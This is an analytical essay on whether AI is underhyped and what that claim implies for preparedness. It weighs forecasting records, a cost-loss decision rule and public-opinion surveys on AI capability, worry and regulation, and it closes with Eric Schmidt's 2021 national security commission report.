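# The claim that AI is underhyped in arguments about preparedness

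## What the claim says and what it needs to support a policy

To call artificial intelligence (AI) underhyped is to claim that it matters more, or will matter sooner, than most people's beliefs or actions suggest. People who claim this usually go on to argue that a government should build, regulate or spend, or that a reader should buy something, because everyone else is underreacting, meaning that they do or believe less than the evidence warrants. The unpreparedness argument is this reasoning from underreaction to a particular policy, purchase or investment.

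People who start from the same premise support opposite policies. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argues in *The AI revolution is underhyped*, a TED interview, that people underrate AI, and he wants the United States to win the race to superintelligent systems, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Schmidt Warns Congress* (2025). More than 1,350 employees of the companies building the most advanced models take the speed of development just as seriously. They signed *Pacing the frontier*, which 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes as a call for an international effort to develop tools for managing that speed, which governments would need in order to slow development. Yglesias (2026) writes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that people worried about AI risk have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, along the lines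 of "buy Nvidia", the company that makes the leading AI chips, so the same person may want AI slowed and own shares in it.

Opposite premises can also lead to the same policy. *It's time to end the hyperbole about AI* (2026), an editorial in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, argues that people make too much of AI but still calls for governments to regulate the risks and keep humans in charge. Many people who think AI is underhyped would support the same measures.

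### What "underhyped" can mean

The word "underhyped" doesn't specify what is underrated or who underrates it. The claim could be about AI's present abilities, its future abilities, the speed of change, the danger or the economic value. The people underrating it could be the public, officials, firms or investors. Evidence for one version of the claim is often no evidence for another.

The claim is best supported on the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. In August 2025, Todd forecast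 that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was bolder than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94 percent by September. In December 2024, the median guess among more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

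None of this applies to the economy as a whole. Most of the forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and they were right. But the same forecasters underestimated sales. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. "Economic value" therefore needs to be split again into what AI companies earn and what everyone else gains.

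The economist Tyler Cowen distinguishes what AI can do from how fast it will change the economy. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) summarises a keynote in which Cowen expects AI to change jobs and social status radically but to raise growth only from about 2 percent a year to about 2.5, because human bottlenecks limit its effect. After twenty years, the extra half point would leave the economy about 10 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. That is a large gain but far short of an industrial revolution in a decade, so whether his view implies that AI is underhyped depends on whose forecast it is compared with.

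Speech recognition is an older case in which people predicted a real ability but got the date wrong. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026), who worked in the field, recalls that researchers in the 1990s thought natural spoken conversation with machines was a few years away, and kept saying so for decades. Bill Gates at various times gave 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015 as the year speech recognition would become mainstream. Machines did become able to hold a conversation, but nearly thirty years later and with a completely different technology. Someone who called speech recognition underhyped in 1997 was right about the ability, but could have ruined a company by acting on it at once.

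A speaker can also think that AI's abilities are underhyped and its dangers overhyped. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm a16z invests in AI companies, holds this view. In the conversation published as a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), he argued that AI could greatly amplify human potential and that fears of existential catastrophe were misplaced. In Andreessen and Girishankar's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), he said the largest effects were still to come and blamed regulation, policy and infrastructure for many of the biggest obstacles. But according to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he considers both utopians and doomers "too optimistic about the pace of change".

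A person can consistently raise their estimate of AI's ability without raising their estimate of its danger, because harm also depends on who controls a system, what it tends to do and what defences exist. But a more able system can usually do more damage, so anyone who takes this position should give a reason. Messer (2026) gives an inadequate one in *The death of humanity*. He writes that hardly anyone is naming the benefits now arriving, and that most people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous because the danger makes them important. Messer co-founded an AI company, so the same objection about motive applies to him. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, whichever side makes it, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

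### The steps from the claim to a policy

To justify a policy on the grounds that AI is underhyped, someone has to show that there is a gap between what people believe or do and what the evidence warrants. They also have to identify the specific matter the gap concerns, and show that a named action would help with that matter and that its benefits would outweigh its downsides.

Showing the gap takes two kinds of evidence. The first is a difference between what AI company staff or experts expect of AI and what the general public expects, which surveys can measure. The second is evidence of who is nearer the truth, because disagreement alone doesn't show that the public is wrong. Scored forecasts like Todd's provide this, at least for speed. It also matters which kind of underreaction the speaker has found, because beliefs, worry, behaviour, spending and law need not move together. A legislature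 can spend heavily on chip factories without any plan for laid-off clerks, and a voter can be very worried about AI and do nothing about it.

It is easy to lose sight of the specific matter because people use "AI" so loosely. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a linguist's history of the term, argues that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate, recommend films, match photographs of faces and generate text. Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, writes that until about 2022 people tended to call what computers could already do "machine learning" and what they could not yet do "artificial intelligence". Now one name covers mundane, cutting-edge and fictitious technology, which he finds useful for the industry and annoying for everyone else. He gives the example of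 a journalist who tried to live without AI for two days and put his phone in a drawer because spam filters use machine learning.

Karpf goes further and calls the promised AI future "vaporware", a product that a company announces but never delivers. The results Todd records make that harder to accept, since much of what counted as the AI future in early 2025 had arrived by the autumn of 2026. Karpf's point about the word "AI" still holds. Success at mathematics is a reason to revise expectations about mathematics, and perhaps about other work where a computer can check the answer. Extending those expectations to policing, schools or share prices requires a further argument, and using the word "AI" for all of them can hide that need.

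In *We Are Still Underreacting on AI*, Buttigieg (2025) specifies who is unprepared and for what, but not which policies should follow. By "we", the former US transportation secretary means American society, particularly the political and policy world and his own Democratic Party. Beyond the physical dangers, he says they are unready for AI's effects on wealth and poverty, work and unemployment, citizenship and power, and isolation and belonging, and he expects some of these effects within three to five years. He asks for political attention and for as much economic and political imagination as the Great Depression called for. A reader who agrees with every sentence could support retraining grants, a tax on data centres, a shorter working week or a ban on some uses of AI. Essays of this kind put a subject on the agenda, which may be all Buttigieg wanted at that stage, but nobody can yet say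 whether the benefits of what he wants done would outweigh the drawbacks.

### When a higher estimate changes a decision

Weather forecasters have had a rule for that last step since the early twentieth century. David Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, explains it for someone who can pay a cost *C* for protection against an event that would otherwise cause a loss *L*. Take all the days on which the forecast probability of the event is *p*. Protecting on those days costs *C* every time. Not protecting costs *L* on a fraction *p* of them and nothing on the rest, or *pL* on average. Protection is the cheaper course when *C* is less than *pL*, and so the rule is to act when

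*p* > *C* / *L*.

The ratio on the right is the action threshold, the probability above which a precaution is worth its cost. It differs from one person to the next. Richardson quotes studies that put it at 0.03 for drying raisins, between 0.02 and 0.05 for orchards and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. If a raisin grower and a road crew each face an 8 percent chance of damaging weather, the grower should cover the fruit and the crew should not grit the roads, even if they agree on the forecasts.

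Preparedness means taking measures before a possible harm or change to reduce its damage or make use of it. For preparedness in general, *L* has to be the avoidable loss, which is the part that the measure would prevent. Suppose a hospital group fears that attackers using AI will shut down its network this year. A backup system costs $2 million and would save $100 million if the attack came, so the threshold for buying it is a 2 percent chance of attack. If the board is then persuaded that AI is underhyped and raises its estimate from 5 percent to 20 percent, the decision stays the same, because the backup was already worth buying at 5 percent. The new estimate would change the decision about a precaution that costs $10 million and prevents the same loss, because the threshold would be 10 percent.

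| Cost of the precaution | Action threshold | At an estimate of 5% | At an estimate of 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 million | 2% | Worth it | Worth it |
| $10 million | 10% | Not worth it | Worth it |
| $30 million | 30% | Not worth it | Not worth it |

In this example the change of mind affects only precautions that cost between $5 million and $20 million. If the hospital has still not bought the $2 million backup, its estimate of the danger is not the obstacle. Perhaps no one has the job of buying it, or the budget for the year has gone, and a further round of alarming talks about AI will not help with either. (The higher estimate could move the backup up a queue of competing purchases, since its expected net saving rises from $3 million to $18 million.)

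How well the measure works matters as much as the probability. If the backup would save only $25 million of the $100 million, the threshold rises from 2 percent to 8 percent, and the board's change of mind now affects the decision. A speaker who warns of human extinction can make *L* so large that the threshold falls almost to zero. Any estimate of the probability then exceeds the threshold, so the dispute has to be about whether the proposed measure would avert the loss.

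Because thresholds differ, a bare warning helps only some listeners. In Richardson's figures for yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead, users with a threshold near 0.3 gained up to 40 percent of the benefit of a perfect forecast, while users below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing. Forecasts that gave a probability helped a much wider range of users, because each could apply their own threshold. "AI is underhyped, so prepare" is a yes-or-no forecast, because the speaker has chosen a threshold for the audience, usually without stating it.

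*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. Answering his call costs $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The threshold is therefore 10 percent, and the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is higher than that. Up to nine in ten shouts may then be false alarms, whereas the villagers in the fable stop responding after two or three.

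Real audiences also tire of false alarms, so Roulston and Smith assumed in their model that fewer people respond when warnings are issued at lower probabilities. In their simplest version, where precautions cost little compared with the loss, the best threshold for issuing a warning rises to about 58 percent, close to the 60 percent that Britain's Met Office was using for its early warnings of severe weather. This is only weak support for keeping quiet about AI until one is fairly sure. When the event is rare and the audience very impatient, they found that raising the threshold cut the expected cost by less than 5 percent, and they had to assume the link between false alarms and compliance because good measurements were lacking. They would rather have forecasters state the probability and let the people who bear the costs decide.

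Meteorologists can compare thousands of forecasts with what followed and correct their probabilities. Forecasters of AI can do this for benchmark scores and company revenue, as Todd did, but they have no past cases of very powerful AI arriving. No model can make up for that, so any number someone gives for its arrival is a judgement.

### Why the premise does not fix the direction of policy

Gritting a road costs the same whether or not frost comes, and does no extra damage if it does. Building AI faster is a different sort of action, because its main benefit and its main harm both depend on the event in question. Let *p* be the chance that very powerful AI is near. If it is near, building faster brings a gain *B*, such as a lead over a rival country or earlier medicines, and an added harm *A*, such as accidents that more time for testing would have prevented. The effort has a cost *C* in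 either case. The value of building faster is then

*p*(*B* − *A*) − *C*.

Suppose *B* is 10 and *C* is 1, and two people disagree only about the harm, *A*. The first puts *A* at 4. While she thinks the chance is 0.1, the value of building faster is 0.1 × 6 − 1 = −0.4, so she opposes it. The claim that AI is underhyped then persuades her that the chance is 0.4. The value rises to 0.4 × 6 − 1 = 1.4, and she now supports building faster. The second person puts *A* at 16. If he raises his estimate of the chance by the same amount, the value falls from −1.6 to −3.4, so he opposes building faster much more strongly than before.

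The two were 1.2 apart and voted the same way when the chance was 0.1, but at 0.4 they are 4.8 apart and on opposite sides. The argument that AI is nearer than people think has moved both of them and quadrupled their disagreement, because *p* multiplies the existing difference between *B* and *A*. Suppose slowing down also costs 1 and has the reverse effects. Its value to the man who fears the larger harm is then *p*(*A* − *B*) − 1, which rises from −0.4 to 1.4, just as the value of speeding up did for the woman.

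People who want AI built faster and people who want it slowed therefore disagree mostly about *A* and *B*, and no amount of evidence that the public underrates AI will settle that disagreement. Andreessen's case depends on a small *A*. A case for racing China needs a large *B*, which requires that China is a close competitor, that being first brings a lasting advantage, and that China does not speed up in response. The formula leaves a lot out. It treats *p* as fixed, though building faster would bring powerful AI nearer, and it adds up gains and harms that may fall on different people.

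The premise does strengthen the case for measures that only reduce harm, because a higher *p* can only increase their expected benefit. Suppose that development will go fast regardless and that better testing would cut *A* from 16 to 4. The testing then saves an expected 12*p*, which is 1.2 when *p* is 0.1 and 4.8 when it is 0.4. By the weather forecasters' rule, testing that costs 2 is worthwhile in the second case but not in the first. People who disagree about speed could still accept this reasoning.

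Investors make a different calculation. Suppose a share costs 20 and will be worth 100 if powerful AI is near and nothing if it is not. A buyer who puts the chance at 0.4 expects a return of 40 on the 20 spent. This calculation leaves out *A* because most of the harm would fall on other people, so someone can consistently want AI slowed and still buy Nvidia, provided the profits arrive before the catastrophe. But whether the share is worth buying also depends on what other investors believe, because they set the price. If they already put the chance at 0.4, the share costs 40 and the buyer can expect no profit, even if the general public thinks the chance is much lower.

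### Four questions for any warning of unpreparedness

1. Whom does the speaker accuse of underreacting, and to what?
2. What action does the speaker ask for?
3. What could the audience check at the time?
4. What did people decide, and with what result?

Checking matters most when the speaker has information that the audience cannot see, as company staff and intelligence officials often do, or stands to gain from the proposed action. Sometimes listeners can check whether people have underestimated AI but not whether the proposed policy would help. For example, a published benchmark score may show that AI has improved faster than forecasters expected without showing whether a subsidy would work.

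A warning is a false alarm if no harm follows and none would have followed without precautions. If precautions prevented the harm, the warning was a success, though to an outside observer it can look like a false alarm. A missed warning is a correct one that the people able to act on it ignored or received too late. Neither a false alarm nor a missed warning shows by itself how well the speaker reasoned. The shepherd boy who calls out at a 10 percent chance of a wolf could be wrong nine times out of ten and still be giving the village good advice. How the villagers responded, what they gave up to do so and how many sheep they saved are separate matters, since people can respond badly to a true warning.

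## What surveys show about whether the public underreacts

Surveys can help test the claim that the public underreacts to AI. The nonpartisan Pew Research Center has asked US adults almost directly whether AI is underhyped. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, described the results to the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025. Thirty-six percent thought people were making AI a smaller deal than it really is, 36 percent thought they were describing it about right, and 21 percent thought they were making it a bigger deal than it is.

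So more than a third of the public already agreed that AI is underhyped. They could still be underreacting, because someone can think AI is underhyped and do nothing about it, or expect a lot from it and still expect too little. Belief, worry, behaviour and demand for policy each need to be compared with a benchmark of what the evidence warrants, and nobody has such a benchmark for some of them.

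### What people expect AI to be able to do

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) starts from the question of why forecasts of AI's economic effects differ so widely. It compares the public's expectations with those of employees at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its employees. One set of questions asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled expert, whether or not anyone used it for that. The tasks ranged from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about the future.

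| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 (people with jobs) | 28% | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 (people with jobs) | 5% | over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (people who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
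| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

Only the Nobel question is about the same thing for both groups. The questions about work are about each person's own job, and jobs differ. A roofer who expects AI to do a tenth of her work by 2030 and a programmer at Anthropic who expects it to do nine tenths of his could both be right. Anthropic is also an unusual place to work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for an employee, worked six hours there for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

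The company also collected the two sets of answers differently, according to a summary of the report on a Korean developers' forum, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Morning Consult surveyed the US adults through an opt-in online panel, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the adult population. Staff from every department answered an unweighted internal poll. Between 12 and 21 percent of the US adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those answers. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. If the share of "don't know" answers to the Nobel question fell in that range, 31 to 34 percent of all the adults asked said yes. Including the "don't know" answers widens the gap between the groups, but people who gave that answer didn't underestimate AI.

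Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in late September, during a month when public attention to AI surged. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39 to 44 percent, the largest change on any question.

The researchers calculated the growth figures by putting each person's answers into Anthropic's model of the economy. NPR's *A new Anthropic model* (2026) explains that the results depend on how capable AI becomes, how quickly firms adopt it, whether it supports or replaces workers, and whether displaced workers find something else to do. Respondents did not have to agree with the resulting figure, or even see it. An economy growing 17.1 percent a year would double in under four and a half years, while one growing 5.4 percent would take about thirteen. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference, and people's experience of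 those savings varies with their jobs.

The 5.4 percent growth implied by the median American's answers is more than twice Tyler Cowen's forecast of 2.5 percent. It is far too high if Cowen is right and far too low if Anthropic's staff are right.

Among both US workers and staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about as strong in each group. Sacher and colleagues infer that the groups differ in their experience of what AI can do rather than in their theories of the labour market. A public with the staff's expectations of AI would therefore probably worry more about unemployment than it does now, so a company that convinces people its products are capable may also add to that worry.

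### Whose expectations are nearer the truth

Staff opinion isn't a measure of the truth. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to take a job at an AI company, and once there they stand to gain if customers and investors agree with them. They also talk to one another at work, so their 1,334 answers are far from independent. However, they build and use the most advanced models daily, which is why the researchers chose them for the comparison.

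Scored forecasts are better evidence, and on the speed of AI progress they favour the staff, since Todd found the public less accurate than the leaders of AI companies. The August respondents answered before AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in September. The majority who did not expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 now look too cautious, although there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics and a discovery in chemistry or medicine usually needs months of laboratory work.

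Other well-informed people give much later dates for a harder milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute asked them when AI would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

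Those dates are compatible with a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. AI could make one in 2028 and still be worse than a very good diplomat or trial lawyer in 2045, and one such occupation would be enough to delay the institute's milestone. The dates are harder to reconcile with the views of staff at a company where over half expect AI to be able to do most of their work within four years. The superforecasters have been too cautious about AI's abilities but right about GDP and employment, so their record doesn't settle whose expectations are more accurate. Because informed groups differ, anyone who claims that informed people expect AI to transform all office work within a few years needs to specify which group they mean.

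Surveys can suggest that the public expects too much of AI or too little, depending on the question. In the 2023 AIMS survey, described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), the median estimate of when AI would become sentient was five years, and the estimates for human-level AI and superintelligence were similarly short. But that median covers only people who expected sentient AI in the future, and a sizeable group said it would never come. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 Swedes about likelihood as well as timing. While 82.6 percent expected medical breakthroughs from AI, only 28.4 percent expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, and they mostly placed it more than twenty years away.

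People who know little about AI do not necessarily underestimate it. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and paid them for correct answers to factual questions. Only 24 percent picked the correct description of how a chatbot such as ChatGPT works from three options, fewer than the third expected from random guessing. Yet most respondents overestimated the number of industrial robots in their country.

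The public underestimates how fast AI's abilities are improving but not what AI can already do, since its views on that largely match those of Anthropic's staff. There is no benchmark yet for judging the public's beliefs about growth and jobs in 2030, because the informed groups disagree with one another more than the public disagrees with some of them.

### How worried people are

Few Americans are complacent about AI. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each. He used only surveys that choose people at random, because panels that anyone can join sometimes give absurd results. In one such panel, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3 percent.

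The results still depend on how the question is worded. Pew and Gallup both offered a middle answer, and in each survey only 9 percent of people chose the positive one. Quinnipiac University found that 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34 percent expected more good than harm. When Ipsos asked in October 2026 about AI's effect on society, 17 percent called it "extremely bad" and 2 percent "extremely good".

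Pew has asked the same basic question since 2021, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results for each year.

| Stronger feeling about AI in daily life | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concern | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Neither (both equal) | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
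| Excitement | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern happened between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The figures then barely moved for three years while AI improved enormously. That could be underreaction, but concern could also have deepened without changing the figures, because respondents were asked only which feeling is stronger. A person who was mildly uneasy in 2023 and is frightened now would give the same answer both times.

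The polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 for the first wave of a survey series called the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026). Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, and 64 percent were worried about losing jobs to AI, ahead of people becoming unable to think for themselves (56 percent) and misinformation (52 percent). Job loss came first in every state and among both Democrats and Republicans. These figures include anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", which is a low bar, yet none of the other 17 harms worried a majority. Respondents tended to worry more about criminals and governments misusing AI than about AI "going rogue".

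The newest measure, the first Axios-CivicScience index, gave a similar result. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz 2026) reports the index, which is based on an online poll of more than 7,300 adults in October 2026. It combines six questions about AI and stood at 41.8, where 50 is neutral. Optimists outnumbered pessimists only on economic growth, by 10 percentage points. On whether AI would create more jobs, pessimists led by 30.4 points. Respondents seem to expect growth without jobs, much as in one of the scenarios in Anthropic's economic model. Berkowitz instead interprets the results as a gap between what people expect AI to do for everyone and for individuals, but total employment is a collective matter too.

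It is unclear whether using AI makes people more or less worried. In the Public Record, 54 percent of people who used AI at work every day feared job loss, compared with 70 percent of those who never used it. However, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a survey of Claude users, found that those whose work Claude had sped up most were more worried about displacement. Both findings could be true if optimists adopt AI sooner and its most effective users then notice how much of their job it can do.

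If experts are the benchmark, the public worries too much about jobs. Yam told Wiblin that in Pew's surveys, 56 percent of the public and 25 percent of AI experts were highly concerned about AI causing job losses. These experts work on AI, so their own job prospects may affect how they see everyone else's. Still, a speaker who cites experts to show that the public expects too little of AI cannot ignore that experts are less worried about job losses.

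Underreaction to the risk of extinction is harder to assess. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38 percent said "very" and another 35 percent "somewhat". Roser takes this to mean that 73 percent believe there is a risk, which may well be true, but the poll didn't measure how large they think the risk is. Someone who puts it at 1 percent has good reason to be very concerned. Experts don't agree on a probability to compare the answers with, so nobody can say whether 73 percent is too high or too low.

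Voters can also tell pollsters they are very concerned about AI without considering it when they vote. None of the five questions that Roser charted makes people choose between AI and other issues, such as prices, crime or health care. Battiston and colleagues found that AI and automation did not feature prominently in party platforms or in parties' social media posts in Europe or the United States, and in September 2025 Wiblin was still asking what would happen if AI became a top-level political issue. The public is worried about AI, but may not yet rank it high enough for that worry to affect how people vote.

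### What people do about it

Most Americans had tried AI by 2025, but few relied on it. According to surveys collected in Brookings' *How are Americans using AI*, 39.6 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024. In a 2025 YouGov survey, 56 percent of adults used AI tools and 28 percent used them at least weekly. Only about 6 percent of people in the Public Record used AI every day both at work and at home.

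People in the field tend to misjudge how often the public uses AI. Yam said that nearly 80 percent of experts thought Americans interacted with AI several times a day or almost constantly, whereas 27 percent of Americans said they did. Some of the gap may exist because people don't notice the AI in a search engine or a spam filter. But an expert who overestimates how much the public uses AI could easily mistake people's inexperience with it for a lack of concern.

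In one part of the Public Record, worry and behaviour hardly matched, and the people most at risk of depending on AI were, if anything, the least worried about it. Anthropic asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. About a fifth of those who worried about becoming dependent on AI expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who did not worry about it.

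Battiston and colleagues measured political action directly. They asked respondents to choose one of three petitions about AI and automation: one optimistic, one pessimistic and one balanced. At the end of the survey, respondents received a link to sign their chosen petition on Change.org. Almost 43 percent said they intended to sign, but about 3 percent did. The researchers point out that 3 percent of the population would still amount to 6.8 million signatures in the United States.

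Whether the missing 40 percent shows underreaction depends on what a signature would have achieved. One more name on a petition changes almost nothing, so by the weather forecasters' rule it may not be worth even a minute's effort. Similarly, a worker worried about losing her job may be right that the danger is high and still not know what would make her safer. She could waste a year training for an occupation that AI then takes over. People do less than their stated worries would suggest, but no one has established what they ought to be doing, so there is no standard for judging whether they underreact.

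### What people want governments to do

Most people say they want government action. In the Public Record, 71 percent of Americans thought the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans. Battiston and colleagues found a similar share, 64 percent, across their three countries. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely US voters, majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

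The institute works on AI policy and has an interest in that result. An off switch is also easy to support when the question leaves out its downsides and who could use it. Agreement shrinks as the questions become more specific. When Anthropic asked about eight areas of policy, majorities supported more than a minimal government role only in privacy (56 percent) and child safety (52 percent). When people were asked to choose the three measures that would do most to make AI benefit humanity, 47 percent included making companies legally liable for harm and 44 percent included putting safety before growth, but only 27 percent included slowing development.

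There is even less agreement on economic policy. *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), by CSAIP, a group that wants the gains from AI to reach everyone, describes tests of 79 policies, including taxes on AI, wage insurance and a national wealth fund. The surveys included arguments for and against. The group found growing anxiety about job displacement but no consensus about remedies.

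People also have firm views on smaller matters. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) report in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that 60 percent of US adults were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. Most were open to AI handling administrative and medical tasks, but they largely wanted a person to check its work. A hospital or a legislature could require such checks regardless of when anyone expects superintelligence.

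The public does not underreact in its general demand for regulation. Battiston and colleagues conclude that, if anything, this demand is going unmet, in which case politicians would be the ones underreacting. There is no benchmark for judging whether the public underreacts on particular measures, because support for a policy in a poll is weak evidence of whether the policy would work.

The public may also distrust the people most eager to say that AI is underhyped. Only 15 percent of Americans in the Public Record trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, fewer than trusted the federal government (20 percent) or independent experts (43 percent). An AI company's warning may be well founded and still persuade few people that the company should decide how to respond.

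### Whether an earlier date changes people's minds

People who call AI underhyped often assume that the public would demand action if it knew how little time was left. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, tested this by randomly assigning 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to be able to replace workers in a wide range of occupations, from software engineers to nurses. Their texts differed only in whether it would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no timeline. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, said how worried they were, and gave their views on policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

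Shorter timelines generally made people no more worried about losing their jobs and no more supportive of any of these policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a timeline, those people were more concerned about technological unemployment than the fourth group, but they wanted the same policies. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an article from Menon's university, only the 2060 date raised worry about job loss significantly when the researchers took each date separately. They suggest that people may have found it more believable than a warning of imminent disruption. (The article's headline goes too far, since reading any of the timelines did raise concern a little.)

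The experiment is good evidence that announcing a date does little, but weaker evidence about what would happen if people came to believe the date. Many respondents may not have believed the timelines they read, since the timelines hardly changed their own estimates of when job losses would come. Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024, when a warning of imminent job losses was harder to believe than it would be now. Seeing an employer replace half the office with AI agents is a different kind of evidence from reading a paragraph in an online survey.

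With about 610 people in each group, the researchers might also have missed an effect of 3 or 4 percentage points, which could decide a close vote. Two groups would have to differ by nearly 6 points on a yes-or-no question for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual level.

Battiston and colleagues surveyed more than four times as many people and did find effects of about that size. They showed some respondents a short statement from a fictitious politician instead of a date. A pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, raised the share who wanted government intervention by 6.7 points. A balanced statement raised it by 4 points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. So an argument about AI's effect on workers, combined with a promise to act, can shift demand for policy a little, even if a date on its own does not.

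More demand for policy did not lead to more action, however. People who read the optimistic or balanced statement became about 3 points less willing to sign a petition, even though the balanced statement made its readers more likely to say that politicians should intervene. Battiston and colleagues think this may help to explain why politicians hesitate to campaign on AI.

Neither experiment followed people for long enough to see whether they changed jobs, learned new skills or voted differently. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a newer experiment scheduled for 16 to 27 June 2026, comes closer. It was designed to assign participants at random to different videos and to different information about capital, then ask about jobs, income, redistribution and regulation of AI. It would also record whether each participant opted in to an offer of help with learning new skills, which takes more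 commitment than telling a pollster that one is worried.

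## Eric Schmidt and the case for building faster, 2021 to 2025

Well before ChatGPT came out, Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, was telling the US government that Americans underrated AI. His warning included sums of money, dates and amounts of electrical power, which makes it easier to check than most. From 2019 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan body that Congress set up. Its 15 members were technologists, executives, academics and national security professionals.

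### The 2021 commission

Schmidt and his vice chair, Robert Work, opened NSCAI's *Final Report* in March 2021 with a letter saying that Americans had "not yet grappled with just how profoundly" AI would affect their economy, security and welfare. They added that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They first criticized Americans in general, but nearly all their evidence concerns the federal government, which had "only a few small AI programs", and China, which they considered an AI peer in many areas.

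They conceded that much about AI's power and limits was still unknown, but they borrowed an argument from Henry Kissinger for acting anyway. He argued that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know least, and have often lost it by the time they know enough. That is a good reason not to wait for certainty, but it applies equally to every early warning, including the mistaken ones, so leaders can't use it to decide which warnings to act on.

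In the letter, Schmidt and Work asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research and perhaps $35 billion to revive advanced chip making in the United States. They also wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, an academy to train technologists for government, a civilian reserve and easier immigration for skilled workers. They set the military and the intelligence agencies a deadline of 2025 to become "AI-ready". They called the research money a "modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow.

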